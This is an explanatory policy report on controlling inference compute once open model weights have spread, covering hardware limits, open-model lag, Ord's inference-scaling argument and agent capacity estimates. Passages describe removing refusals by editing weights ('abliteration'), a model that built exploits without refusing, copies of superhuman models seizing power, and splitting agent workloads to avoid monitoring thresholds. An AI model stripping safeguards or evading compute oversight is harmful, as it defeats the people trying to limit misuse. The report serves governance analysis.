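# Control of inference compute after AI model weights have spread

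## What running a model requires once its weights are public

Inference compute is the computing power used to run an AI model after it has been trained. Interest in controlling it arises because running a model takes hardware as well as the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can take them back. But chips, memory and electricity can't be copied like files, and the largest models need more of them than most people own.

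### Weights, training and release

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights (also called parameters) are the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, a developer runs huge amounts of text through the function and adjusts the weights until its outputs improve. During inference, which comes after training, the weights stay fixed and chips apply them to new input. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that many copies of a model can run at this stage. This matters most for agents, which are models run in a loop with tools to carry out many-step tasks by themselves. Running a thousand agents takes about a thousand times as much computing as running one, even though they all use the same file of weights.

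A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can log those requests, suspend an account, change the model or withdraw it. The developer has none of these controls over a copy on someone else's computer. Researchers value open weights for this reason. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, notes that researchers can rerun open weights indefinitely, whereas a hosted commercial model may change over time. The developer loses the same controls if the weights leak.

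Nobody can count on a model's safeguards to work once its weights have been downloaded. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded a Chinese model's weights from the public sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using the developer's service. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working software exploits. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompting. Someone who has the weights can also edit them to remove refusals, a technique called abliteration. A self-hosted copy also lacks the separate filters that companies place around their hosted models, because those filters run on the companies' own machines.

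### How a model produces text

Models read and write in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. They produce an answer in two phases, which *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes from the standpoint of chip design at Google.

In the first phase, prefill, the chips process all the input tokens at once. For each token, they compute intermediate results called keys and values and store them in the KV cache. In the second phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so the chips can't start on one until they have finished the last. The KV cache lets the chips avoid reprocessing the whole conversation at every step, but it takes up memory in proportion to the combined length of the input and output.

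Prefill involves a lot of arithmetic on data the chip has already loaded, so the chip's calculating speed limits how fast it runs. Decode involves little arithmetic per byte. To produce a single token for a single user, the chip must fetch the weights it needs from memory, use each of them once, and then fetch them again for the next token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the arithmetic units as sitting idle during these fetches. The survey expresses the limit with a standard engineering rule that a chip's throughput can't exceed either its peak arithmetic rate or the product of its memory bandwidth (the bytes it can fetch per second) and the operations it performs on each byte. In decode, that product is usually the lower limit.

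This bottleneck has been getting worse. By Ma and Patterson's figures, one measure of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. To reduce the problem, data-center chips use high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack in layers and mount right beside the processor. One stack of the newest kind delivers about 1,638 GB per second, compared with about 51 GB per second for an ordinary server memory module.

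Memory capacity determines whether a model fits on a machine, and memory bandwidth limits how fast it runs. These two limits have different consequences for control.

### Serving many users at once

Operators usually reduce the idle time of arithmetic units by batching, which means running many requests together so that one fetch of the weights produces a token for each of them. *InfiniLoRA* (2026), a paper on serving systems, reports that one request is enough to keep a chip busy during prefill, but that decode takes tens to hundreds of simultaneous requests to make full use of the memory bandwidth. Someone who runs a big model for a single conversation therefore pays for hardware that is mostly idle, while a company with thousands of customers, or one person with a few hundred agents, spreads the same cost over all of them. This gives operators an economic incentive to concentrate hardware,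 whether or not governments want them to.

Memory limits how many requests a machine can batch, because each request needs its own KV cache. *PipeMax* (2026) reports that with Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, 512 simultaneous requests of 1,024 tokens each need about 133 GB of cache. That is roughly a quarter of a megabyte per token, and the total is about twice the size of the model's weights at 16 bits each. An agent that has spent hours reading files and running commands may have a hundred times as much context as one of these requests. Engineers have found several ways to compress the cache, so the memory needed per token varies a good deal between models, but it never falls to zero. The number of agents that fit on a given machine therefore depends heavily on how much context each one has to keep.

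### Fitting a trillion parameters into memory

Two design choices explain how open-weight models grew to their present size while remaining affordable to run.

The first is the mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary model, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model replaces one large component with many smaller "experts" and adds a router that picks only a few of them for each token (*Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space*, 2026). NVIDIA (2026) lists Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at one trillion parameters, of which each token uses about 32 billion, with the router choosing 8 of 384 experts. The arithmetic per token is therefore closer to that of a 32-billion-parameter model.

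A mixture-of-experts model with 384 experts must keep all of them in accessible memory, even though each token uses only a few, because the router may pick any expert for the next token. Ma and Patterson accordingly count mixture-of-experts designs among the trends that make inference harder, even though they make training cheaper. Batching also helps less at small scale, because two users' tokens will mostly use different experts and the chips must fetch both sets.

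The other design choice is quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Developers have commonly used 16 bits per weight; 8 and 4 are now routine. The memory that the weights occupy follows directly:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 500 GB, and storing context takes additional memory. Some open-weight models are now larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters for the company's July 2026 model, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives 3 trillion for its successor.

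| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 trillion | 6,000 GB | 3,000 GB | 1,500 GB |

These figures are minimums. A quantized file also holds scale factors that convert the small numbers back to their proper range. In *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4*, a repackaged version of that model, every 32 weights share one 8-bit factor, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight and would bring 500 GB to about 530. Some parts of a model usually stay at higher precision as well. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used a public 4-bit copy of an older trillion-parameter Kimi model so that it would fit on the available chips. That copy compresses most of the experts and leaves the rest at 16 bits.

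Storing a model's weights at 8 or 4 bits apparently does little harm to its performance, at least on the tests people run. CAISI served GLM-5.2 at 8 bits and reproduced the developer's published scores. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights in mind, so the compact version is the intended one. The repackaged Kimi K2.6 scored 89.05% on a standard knowledge test, compared with 89.62% for the official release, but both versions use 4 bits, so the comparison is little evidence of how much is lost in going down from 16.

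Storing 500 GB of weights alone takes seven Nvidia H100s, the data-center chips that analysts often use as a unit of compute, because each has 80 GB of memory. The chips also need fast connections, because they constantly exchange small messages while generating text. A determined user can manage with fewer chips by keeping part of the model in ordinary memory and moving it to the chip as needed, but the model then runs more slowly. That may be acceptable for one patient person with one task, but probably not for someone who wants a thousand agents working at once. Much of the case for controlling inference compute depends on this difference.

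### Why compute came to look governable

The idea that governments could steer AI through its hardware is older than the present generation of open-weight models. Sastry and colleagues gave it an influential statement in February 2024. Their starting point is that AI development draws on data, algorithms and compute, and that the first two are easy to share. One person's copy of a dataset takes nothing away from another's, and the same goes for a trained model. Compute is a physical thing, and they attribute four useful properties to it:

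- It is detectable. Large-scale training and deployment often take thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a lot of power.
- It is excludable: a supplier can keep a particular user away from a chip, which is much harder to do with a file.
- It is quantifiable, in that people can measure, report and verify how much of it someone has.
- Few firms make it. A handful of companies dominate chip design, the most advanced lithography machines and fabrication.

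Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties could let policymakers see who is building what, influence who gets resources, and enforce rules. They acknowledge that the same capability takes less compute over time as algorithms and hardware improve, and that some narrow models are dangerous but need little compute. They also recommend excluding small-scale computing from any such regime, partly to protect privacy.

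Most rules built on this idea concern training, including the legal thresholds based on the number of operations used to train a model. Several of Sastry and colleagues' suggestions also concern training, such as having cloud providers and developers report their training compute, or requiring several parties to agree before a risky training run goes ahead. Others, such as an international chip registry, could apply to inference too. Training is easier to regulate because a frontier training run is one enormous job by one identifiable company, and it happens before anyone can misuse the resulting model. Inference consists of countless jobs of every size, and on the chip a harmful one may look much like a harmless one.

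However, a rule about training can do nothing more once a model's weights are public. The four properties only partly carry over to inference. Chips remain excludable and countable whatever they are running, and the same few firms make them. Detectability weakens because it depended on scale, and running a model can take far less compute than training it.

### How far open-weight models trail

This matters largely because the best models available for download are only months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index and measures how long the best open-weight models take to reach a score that closed models have already reached. It put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and, in May 2026, at four months for the period since January.

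*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer estimate, using a different index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at the level the best publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

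Other methods give longer lags. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026, and its assessment of GLM-5.2 implies about six, since that June release roughly matched a closed model from the previous December. The choice of test seems to explain a good part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Similarly, Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 above Claude Opus 4.6 on coding, but the model did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI built and never published. The short estimates therefore probably understate the lag somewhat. The lag also differs by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking.

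A fair estimate is that open-weight models match the general ability of the best closed models three to eight months after those models' public release. The lag would be longer if measured from when a laboratory first has the closed model in private. If the pattern holds, models that match the general ability of the best closed models of December 2026 will be available for download between the spring and late summer of 2027. Capable users will be able to remove the safeguards, and no one will be able to recall the models. If anyone can get the weights, does controlling the chips still limit harm?

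## The argument that copies matter more than weights, and its critics

Controlling inference compute still matters after a model's weights have spread if running the model costs far more than getting hold of it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued along these lines in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025). The Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in London, published a more cautious revision that October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). The two papers forecast what would happen to AI policy if bigger training runs stopped paying off and developers improved their models mainly by using more compute for each answer. Ord wasn't proposing to control chips, but some of these forecasts support the case for controlling inference compute, while others count against it.

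### From weights to copies

Training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips, and once training is over the developer can use the same chips to run copies of the result. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has put the number of copies in the millions. Ord cares about this number because it determines how much work a new model can do in its first days. It is a simple quotient:

N = C ÷ c

C is the available compute, c is the compute one copy uses, and N is the number of copies that can run at once.

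Inference scaling raises c by spending more compute on each task to get better results from the same model. The model may write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make a hundred attempts and keep the best. Ord gave an extreme example on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A preview of OpenAI's o3 model wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve a puzzle that Ord's ten-year-old can do in a couple of minutes. If c rises a hundredfold and C stays the same, only 1% as many copies can run. The developer could instead keep all the copies and run each one a hundred times more slowly, but the total work per day would fall just as much.

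The next step concerns what the weights are worth. Ord approximates the compute that a system uses over its lifetime as the sum of two products. Training takes the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (D). Deployment takes the number of parameters times the number of questions people ask (Q) times the tokens the model writes per answer (T). Someone who steals or downloads the weights skips the training but pays for all of the deployment. The number of parameters cancels out, which leaves:

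share of total compute saved = D ÷ (D + Q × T)

For a GPT-4-level model, Ord suggests about 10¹³ training tokens and about 1,000 tokens per answer. The table applies the formula to three users of such a model.

| Questions asked | Tokens per answer | Share of compute that free weights save |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 billion | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 100,000 | over 99.99% |

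Ord's figures leave out the constants for operations per parameter per token. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) puts these at about six for training and two for generating text, which would raise the first two figures to roughly 23% and 0.3% without changing the pattern. Free weights save only a small share of the total compute for anyone who runs a model on a commercial scale and has it reason at length. Ord called this position "bring your own compute" in his interview with 80,000 Hours. For someone with a hundred questions, free weights save nearly all of the compute.

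A hundredfold rise in c cuts the number of copies by 99%, but a developer that could have run several million can still run tens of thousands. Someone who stole or downloaded the weights would usually have far fewer chips than the developer, so their C is smaller too. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, drew the reassuring conclusion that if the first superhuman models are very expensive to run, the world may not have enough compute for the number of copies they would need to seize power.

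That reassurance would be temporary, because c also falls. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of a unit of inference dropped by 90% in 18 months. At that rate, spending that supports 100 agents today would support 1,000 agents 18 months from now. The drop comes partly from cheaper chips and partly from better software, and a limit on the number of chips wouldn't stop either. Ord expects these savings to reach a limit eventually but doesn't claim to know what it is. To hold N steady, a government would therefore have to keep reducing C.

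### How far inference can stand in for training

The size of c depends on how much inference it takes to match a better-trained model. Ord offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer uses 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual measure of training compute) for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A user then gives the model 10,000 times the normal amount of inference. The rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, which Ord rounds to 27, so the model would perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law uses a threshold of 10²⁶. The model would fall below both thresholds despite performing like one above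 them.

The 0.7 is a rough estimate based on a 2021 study of board games and a 2023 analysis by Epoch AI, which together suggest that ten times the inference is often worth three to ten times the pre-training. With that range, the same model could end up anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. The example does not measure what a present-day open-weight model can do.

Increasing training compute also increases the compute needed to run each copy, though by a smaller factor. Developers who want the most from a training budget usually split any increase between more parameters and more data. Ten times the training compute therefore means about three times the parameters, and each copy takes about three times the compute to run. The table uses Ord's rules of thumb to compare this with the two other ways of getting the same improvement.

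| Source of an improvement worth ten times the training compute | Compute per copy | Copies on the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| A tenfold larger training run | about 3 times as much | about 32% |
| More inference on each task | about 27 times as much | about 4% |
| More inference, then distillation into new weights | little or no change | close to 100% |

Ord's scenario assumes that developers rely mostly on extra inference at deployment. The February paper assumes that pre-trained models stay near the level of GPT-4, and the October revision changes this to GPT-5. This assumption has not held up well. Moonshot AI's flagship open-weight models grew from one trillion parameters in Kimi K2.6 to 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3, and each release gives users a real gain in ability that they haven't paid for. The weights are therefore worth more than Ord's scenario implies, although the number of copies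 that can run still depends on chips.

Ord also notes that current inference techniques often hit plateaus that no amount of extra compute can overcome. Long chains of reasoning lose coherence unless the developer has trained the model to sustain them, and a user who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute would probably waste most of it. Developers keep raising the plateau, and OpenAI showed o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. But raising the plateau takes research and further training, so someone who has only the weights and a lot of chips can't easily do it.

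Returns diminish before the plateau. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive a pattern already observed in experiments, in which multiplying compute by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount of accuracy. If going from 40% to 50% on a test takes ten times the compute, going from 50% to 60% takes another factor of ten. Tasks with checkable answers benefit most, because the model can make many attempts and discard the failures. Software exploits fit this description because an attacker can run them to see whether they work. Instructions for making a pathogen fit it less well, because checking them takes a laboratory.

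Distillation is a harder problem for anyone who hopes that c will stay high. In this procedure, a developer has a model reason at length, then trains a new model to give the same answers straight away. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero by repeating this procedure. The program's neural network suggested moves, a search program used thousands of those suggestions to find better ones, and the developers trained the network to predict the improved choices. After 40 days, the program had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The network reached 3,055 without search, because training had put into its weights much of what had once required heavy computation during play.

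If the same thing works for language models, the developer does the long reasoning once, and everyone who downloads the resulting model benefits without repeating it. Ord told 80,000 Hours that there was perhaps a 10% chance of the exact AlphaGo Zero procedure working for language models, but a substantial chance that something like it would. Control of inference compute can fail even without the full, repeated procedure, because a single round of distillation before each open release would already put part of the gain into the weights. The need for long reasoning therefore probably delays the spread of an ability among people with few chips only until somebody releases a model that no longer needs it.

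### Harms that grow with volume and harms that need one success

Ord's argument applies to people who want to run a model at scale. The October revision adds an exception for an actor who wants high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding the information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. Ord points out that inference scaling helps this actor, because spending heavily on a few answers makes more models good enough for the purpose.

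The difference is easy to state in algebra. Let C now be all the compute that an attacker can use, c the compute that one attempt takes, and p the chance that an attempt succeeds. The attacker can make C ÷ c attempts. If the attempts are independent, then:

expected number of successes = (C ÷ c) × p

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^(C ÷ c)

Fraud against the general public, intrusion campaigns against thousands of companies, and the work of a large agent population all do damage roughly in proportion to the number of successes. Cutting C to a hundredth cuts that number to a hundredth. But the same cut may hardly change the chance of at least one success, which is what matters to an attacker who needs only one.

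| Chance per attempt | Attempts | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | 500 | almost 100% |
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 99.4% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

With a 5% chance of success per attempt, the cap prevents 495 out of 500 frauds, but an attacker who needs only one success is still almost certain to get it. When each attempt is very unlikely to succeed, as in the bottom half of the table, a cap protects about equally well against both kinds of harm. Compute limits therefore help against single-success harms while a model is barely capable of the task, but stop helping as it gets better. The formula somewhat overstates the attacker's chances, because copies of one model tend to fail for the same reasons, so their attempts aren't really independent.

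Delay matters less to an attacker who needs to succeed only once. A limit on chips restricts operations per second, so someone with a hundredth of the chips can still do the same calculation by waiting a hundred times longer, provided the model fits in memory. A person designing a weapon may be willing to wait for months. The operator of a fraud ring loses income every month they wait, and an intruder may find that the target has fixed the weakness in the meantime.

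A cap on compute restricts an attacker who wants to run N agents only if the compute those agents need, N × c, is greater than C, the amount the attacker can get. A small model that writes passable scam messages has a very low c, so high-volume fraud can need little hardware. High volume requires a lot of compute only when each unit of work needs a capable model running for a long time. That is probably true of intrusion campaigns by autonomous agents, but often not of mass messaging.

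Hacking can belong in either category, depending on the target. Breaking into ten thousand small businesses takes volume, while breaking into one particular power company takes a single success. A criminal group could also use most of its compute to find one flaw in widely used software, then exploit it everywhere with a script that needs no AI. In that case, a cap would have to work during the search for the flaw.

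### Whether dangerous use would stand out

Even for harms that grow with volume, a government or compute provider has to find the user before it can impose a limit. A training run works best with all its chips in one place, but inference divides easily among many sites, and more companies can supply it. Ord concludes that know-your-customer rules, monitoring of data centers and export controls on chips would all become less effective. Inference scaling may strengthen the economic reason to control compute while making that control harder to carry out.

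Ord was milder in the interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that cloud companies own many of the world's AI chips, so some control over dangerous uses may still be possible if governments know where the chips are and providers have to know their customers. This seems to be the better reading of his evidence. Dividing a job among ten data centers makes it harder to notice, but the job still takes the same total number of chips, and somebody owns each of them. Batching also gives operators a reason to concentrate their hardware, as the previous section explained. However, if a job is split among ten providers, each may see only a customer of modest size.

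*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the inference stage, raises the same problem more generally. Many small, scattered deployments may together use as much compute as one big one without any of them crossing a detection threshold. A shared monitoring system cannot observe a model that runs on a consumer's own machine, and the paper falls back on controlling the hardware itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses small models to challenge the assumption that only actors with powerful compute can make real use of open weights. It cites Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026 with compressed versions for people to run locally.

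This objection has no good answer for small-scale use, but it has a partial one for a large population of capable agents, because small deployments also count toward C. An operator who wants ten thousand such agents on scattered consumer machines has to buy, rent or hijack all those machines and keep them running, which may be possible but takes much more than downloading a file.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2025) describes a rule requiring cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to track each customer's inference. They would tell regulators when a customer's use passed a threshold set above the compute used to train the model, unless the customer was a trusted party. Caputo gives two reasons for doubt. Regulators would have to learn something about what customers are doing, which is more intrusive than counting the chips in a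 training run. And people might reach dangerous capabilities without using an extraordinary amount of compute, in which case their use would look the same as safe use.

A rough calculation supports the second doubt. Ord's figure is 10¹³ training tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one. A customer would therefore have to generate about 3 × 10¹³ tokens before the provider filed a report. An agent writing 50 tokens per second continuously would produce about 1.6 billion a year, so a customer could run some 19,000 agents for a year and stay under the threshold. The real number would be lower because agents also use compute to read, but the threshold would still miss populations large enough to worry about. A lower threshold would catch them, but it would also cover many ordinary software companies.

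A single heavy user is even harder to spot. Ord said in the 80,000 Hours interview that if a company gives one user a million times the normal amount of inference, that user consumes only as much as a million ordinary users. A regulator who adds up total compute might see nothing unusual.

Ord's original paper says the problem with counting inference toward compute thresholds is that it changes what the law regulates. Thresholds for training compute regulate dangerous objects, Ord writes, while a threshold that counted inference would regulate dangerous uses of objects. A developer knows how much compute went into training a model, and that amount is fixed, but the amount used for inference depends on each user's decisions and changes from day to day.

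Caputo nevertheless expects some broader form of compute governance to be necessary, because using a lot of compute fairly reliably improves capabilities in many fields. The two positions are compatible if compute use only determines which customers a provider should ask about. Heavy use can justify asking who a customer is and what its agents are for, but it can't show that the customer is running a fraud ring, since a bank's customer-service agents might use just as much compute. Such screening works for harms that grow with volume, because causing them requires heavy use, but not for someone who needs only a few good answers.

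### Whether lawful users can stay ahead

Another argument is that dangerous models will spread and some misuse will escape control, but lawful users can defend against it because they have much more compute than criminals. Sastry and colleagues expect many risky capabilities to become achievable on "ungovernable compute", such as the consumer hardware that their proposals for governing compute leave alone. They recommend that society promptly use its larger, governable supply to develop defenses.

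Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) supply the underlying model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They treat the performance a developer gets as a function of its spending on training compute, and observe that this function improves each year as chips and algorithms get better. One result is an access effect, where a given level of performance gets cheaper and more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The other is a performance effect, where a given budget buys better performance. The biggest spenders also benefit from this and reach each new level first, so they should usually be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities. They can use the time before others catch up to find and fix weaknesses.

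The model covers developers who train their own systems, so it applies less well when companies release open weights. As Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, a company that publishes its weights lets everyone else skip the cost of training. Lawful developers' lead from better models then shrinks to the lag of some months between closed and open releases.

Large investors' lead in the quantity of inference compute can last longer. Pilz and colleagues note that even when performance approaches a ceiling, these investors may defend effectively by running more copies or faster ones. If defenders and attackers run the same model, the ratio of defending to attacking copies is the defenders' C divided by the attackers' C, because the compute per copy cancels out. More efficient inference therefore doesn't change this ratio, although it steadily erodes a fixed cap on the number of hostile agents. This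 gives governments good reason to care about relative as well as absolute amounts of compute, and it means export controls and customer checks serve a purpose even when some compute gets past them.

However, having more copies helps only if defenders can turn them into protection in time. Daniel Commey has worked out the odds in a simple model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, considers a developer that gives selected defenders a model before releasing its weights to the public. The head start does its job only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before the public release and before sophisticated adversaries obtain an equivalent model some other way. If deployment and acquisition both happen at constant average rates, the probability of this is:

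μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy, λ is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey's illustrative baseline assumes μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95 per year, so defenders take about five months on average and adversaries about a year.

If τ is the lag of open-weight models, the same formula roughly estimates how much that lag helps defenders. With Commey's baseline rates, a three-month lag gives defenders a 42% chance of being ready in time, and an eight-month lag gives them 65%. If defenders take two years on average, which may be realistic for hospitals or water utilities with old equipment, a six-month lag gives them only 18%. The speed of deployment matters more than a few extra months of lead. Large AI companies may use their compute to find flaws quickly, but they don't control how soon hospitals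 fix their servers.

The argument is weakest where attack is inherently easier than defense. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that predict how proteins behave. Even a very capable program may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They single out biotechnology as a field where the spread of models could pose an unacceptable risk regardless of who has more compute. They also warn that developers may miss some dangerous capabilities until a model is already in wide use, which would leave defenders no head start. The argument that lawful users keep an advantage is most convincing for software, where defenders can search the same code as attackers and distribute a fix to every copy.

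### Resilience as an alternative

Some critics reject the approach of keeping dangerous capabilities away from dangerous people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation and argue instead for resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand misuse. Examples include securing software and improving defenses at the points where attacks do damage. They regard nonproliferation as hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread. They also think it makes society brittle, because restrictions concentrate AI in a few hands, where a single failure can undo the protection.

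Commey's model formalizes part of this critique. A restriction delays only people who have no other way to get the capability. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign model, but a volunteer who maintains security software often has none of these options. Commey proves that, under the model's assumptions, restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. At the baseline rates, about 39% of adversaries would still lack a substitute after a year, compared with about 50% of defenders. Releasing the AI model would therefore help defenders more, if it is equally useful to both groups.

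This doesn't show that release is better overall, because a release can't be reversed and gives almost its full benefit to opportunistic attackers, who wouldn't go to the trouble of finding a substitute. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31%, permanently controlling access in 18%, and releasing weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. With a wider range of assumptions, controlled access came out best in 32%. These percentages depend on the chosen assumptions and aren't probabilities, so they settle little about the real world. They are mainly useful for identifying what needs to be measured, above all how quickly each group finds substitutes and how quickly defenders act.

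The critique also applies more strongly to weights than to chips. Once a model is public, nonproliferation of that model has failed, and what matters is how soon each group can put it to use. Commey examines a variant in which adversaries and defenders get the weights on the same day but need up to nine months to deploy them. In this variant, immediate release with safeguards beats a head start only where defenders deploy faster than sophisticated adversaries. If limits on compute delay adversaries more than defenders, they make an open release safer, which advocates of resilience ought to welcome. If they raise the price of chips for everyone, well-funded adversaries will pay, volunteer defenders will drop out, and the critique will apply to limits on compute too.

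The usual defense of nonproliferation is that it need not work alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that terrorists armed with AI could do so much harm that several lines of defense are necessary, including tracking AI chips and preventing their smuggling, keeping the most dangerous weights from rogue actors, and stopping those actors from using dangerous capabilities. On this view, imperfect controls are still worth having. The argument is persuasive for harms that grow with the amount of compute used, because controls that block nine-tenths of the compute prevent about nine-tenths of the damage. It is much weaker for harms that require only one success, since the remaining tenth of the compute may be enough. Most of the protection against those harms has to come from defenses that don't depend on chips.

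## How many agents a given amount of computing power can run

The case for controlling chips after weights have spread depends on how much compute one agent needs. Measurements from 2026 range from about one agent per chip to more than a hundred. The variation comes mainly from how much context each agent carries, which chips it runs on, and whether the software reuses earlier computation.

### A model of the world's serving capacity

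Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the newest chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter open-weight model. It covers the 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million newer GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which together made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that all of these chips are in racks of 72, or about 48,000 racks in total. Nvidia links the chips in each rack so closely that they can work as one machine.

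The model makes one large simplification. A chip can calculate and fetch data at the same time, so a job takes as long as the slower of the two:

time = max(calculation time, data-movement time)

Take a GB200 rack that handles B requests at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. Reading the inputs takes about B milliseconds of calculation and almost no data movement. Writing the outputs takes another 0.5 × B milliseconds of calculation. To write, the rack must also fetch all 500 GB of weights 1,000 times, once for each successive token. At 576 TB per second that takes 868 milliseconds, however many requests share the fetch, and each request's own stored context adds about half a millisecond. Operators can fill the idle time by starting to read the next batch of inputs while the rack is still writing the current outputs. A full cycle then takes:

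time in milliseconds = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

The table works this out for four batch sizes, before any allowance for real-world inefficiency.

| Requests at once | Time per cycle | Rack's output (tokens per second) | Output per request (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 940 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,738 | 2.61 s | 667,000 | 380 |

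Going from 100 simultaneous requests to 869 multiplies the rack's total output by six and slows each user's output by less than a third. Beyond 869, the arithmetic units are fully busy, so adding requests only divides the same output among more users. With 25,000 tokens of input, the units are fully busy at about 130 requests, because the computation needed to relate every token to every earlier one grows with the square of the input's length.

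Epoch AI also accounts for speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. This raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 when data movement is the bottleneck, but does little when calculation is the bottleneck.

Real systems fall short of such figures because chips wait for each other and software adds delays. To correct for this, Epoch AI compared the model's predictions with 111 test runs from a public database kept by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's architecture. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated data speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The correction cut the estimate for a GB200 rack from a little over 600,000 tokens per second to about 400,000. Even the largest runs used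 systems much smaller than a full rack, so the corrected figure still extrapolates well beyond the data.

Together, all 48,000 racks could generate an estimated 20 billion output tokens per second when each request carries 8,000 tokens of input. The estimate falls to 6 billion at 25,000 input tokens and to 500 million at 128,000, a 40-fold drop in output for a 16-fold increase in input.

### Ten thousand agents, as an illustration

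We can convert these totals into a number of agents by assuming that each agent writes 35 tokens per second without a pause. That speed is Epoch AI's rough estimate of the slowest service users find acceptable. The table is an illustration based on Epoch AI's totals and averages over the two types of rack.

| Input per request | Agents per rack | Racks for 10,000 agents | Chips for 10,000 agents |
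|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 11,900 | 0.8 | 60 |
| 25,000 tokens | 3,570 | 2.8 | 200 |
| 128,000 tokens | 300 | 34 | 2,400 |

Even at the longest context, 10,000 agents use less than 0.1% of the chips in the model. All the chips together could run about 14 million agents at that length and 570 million at the shortest. Someone monitoring only the world's total compute use would not notice 10,000 agents.

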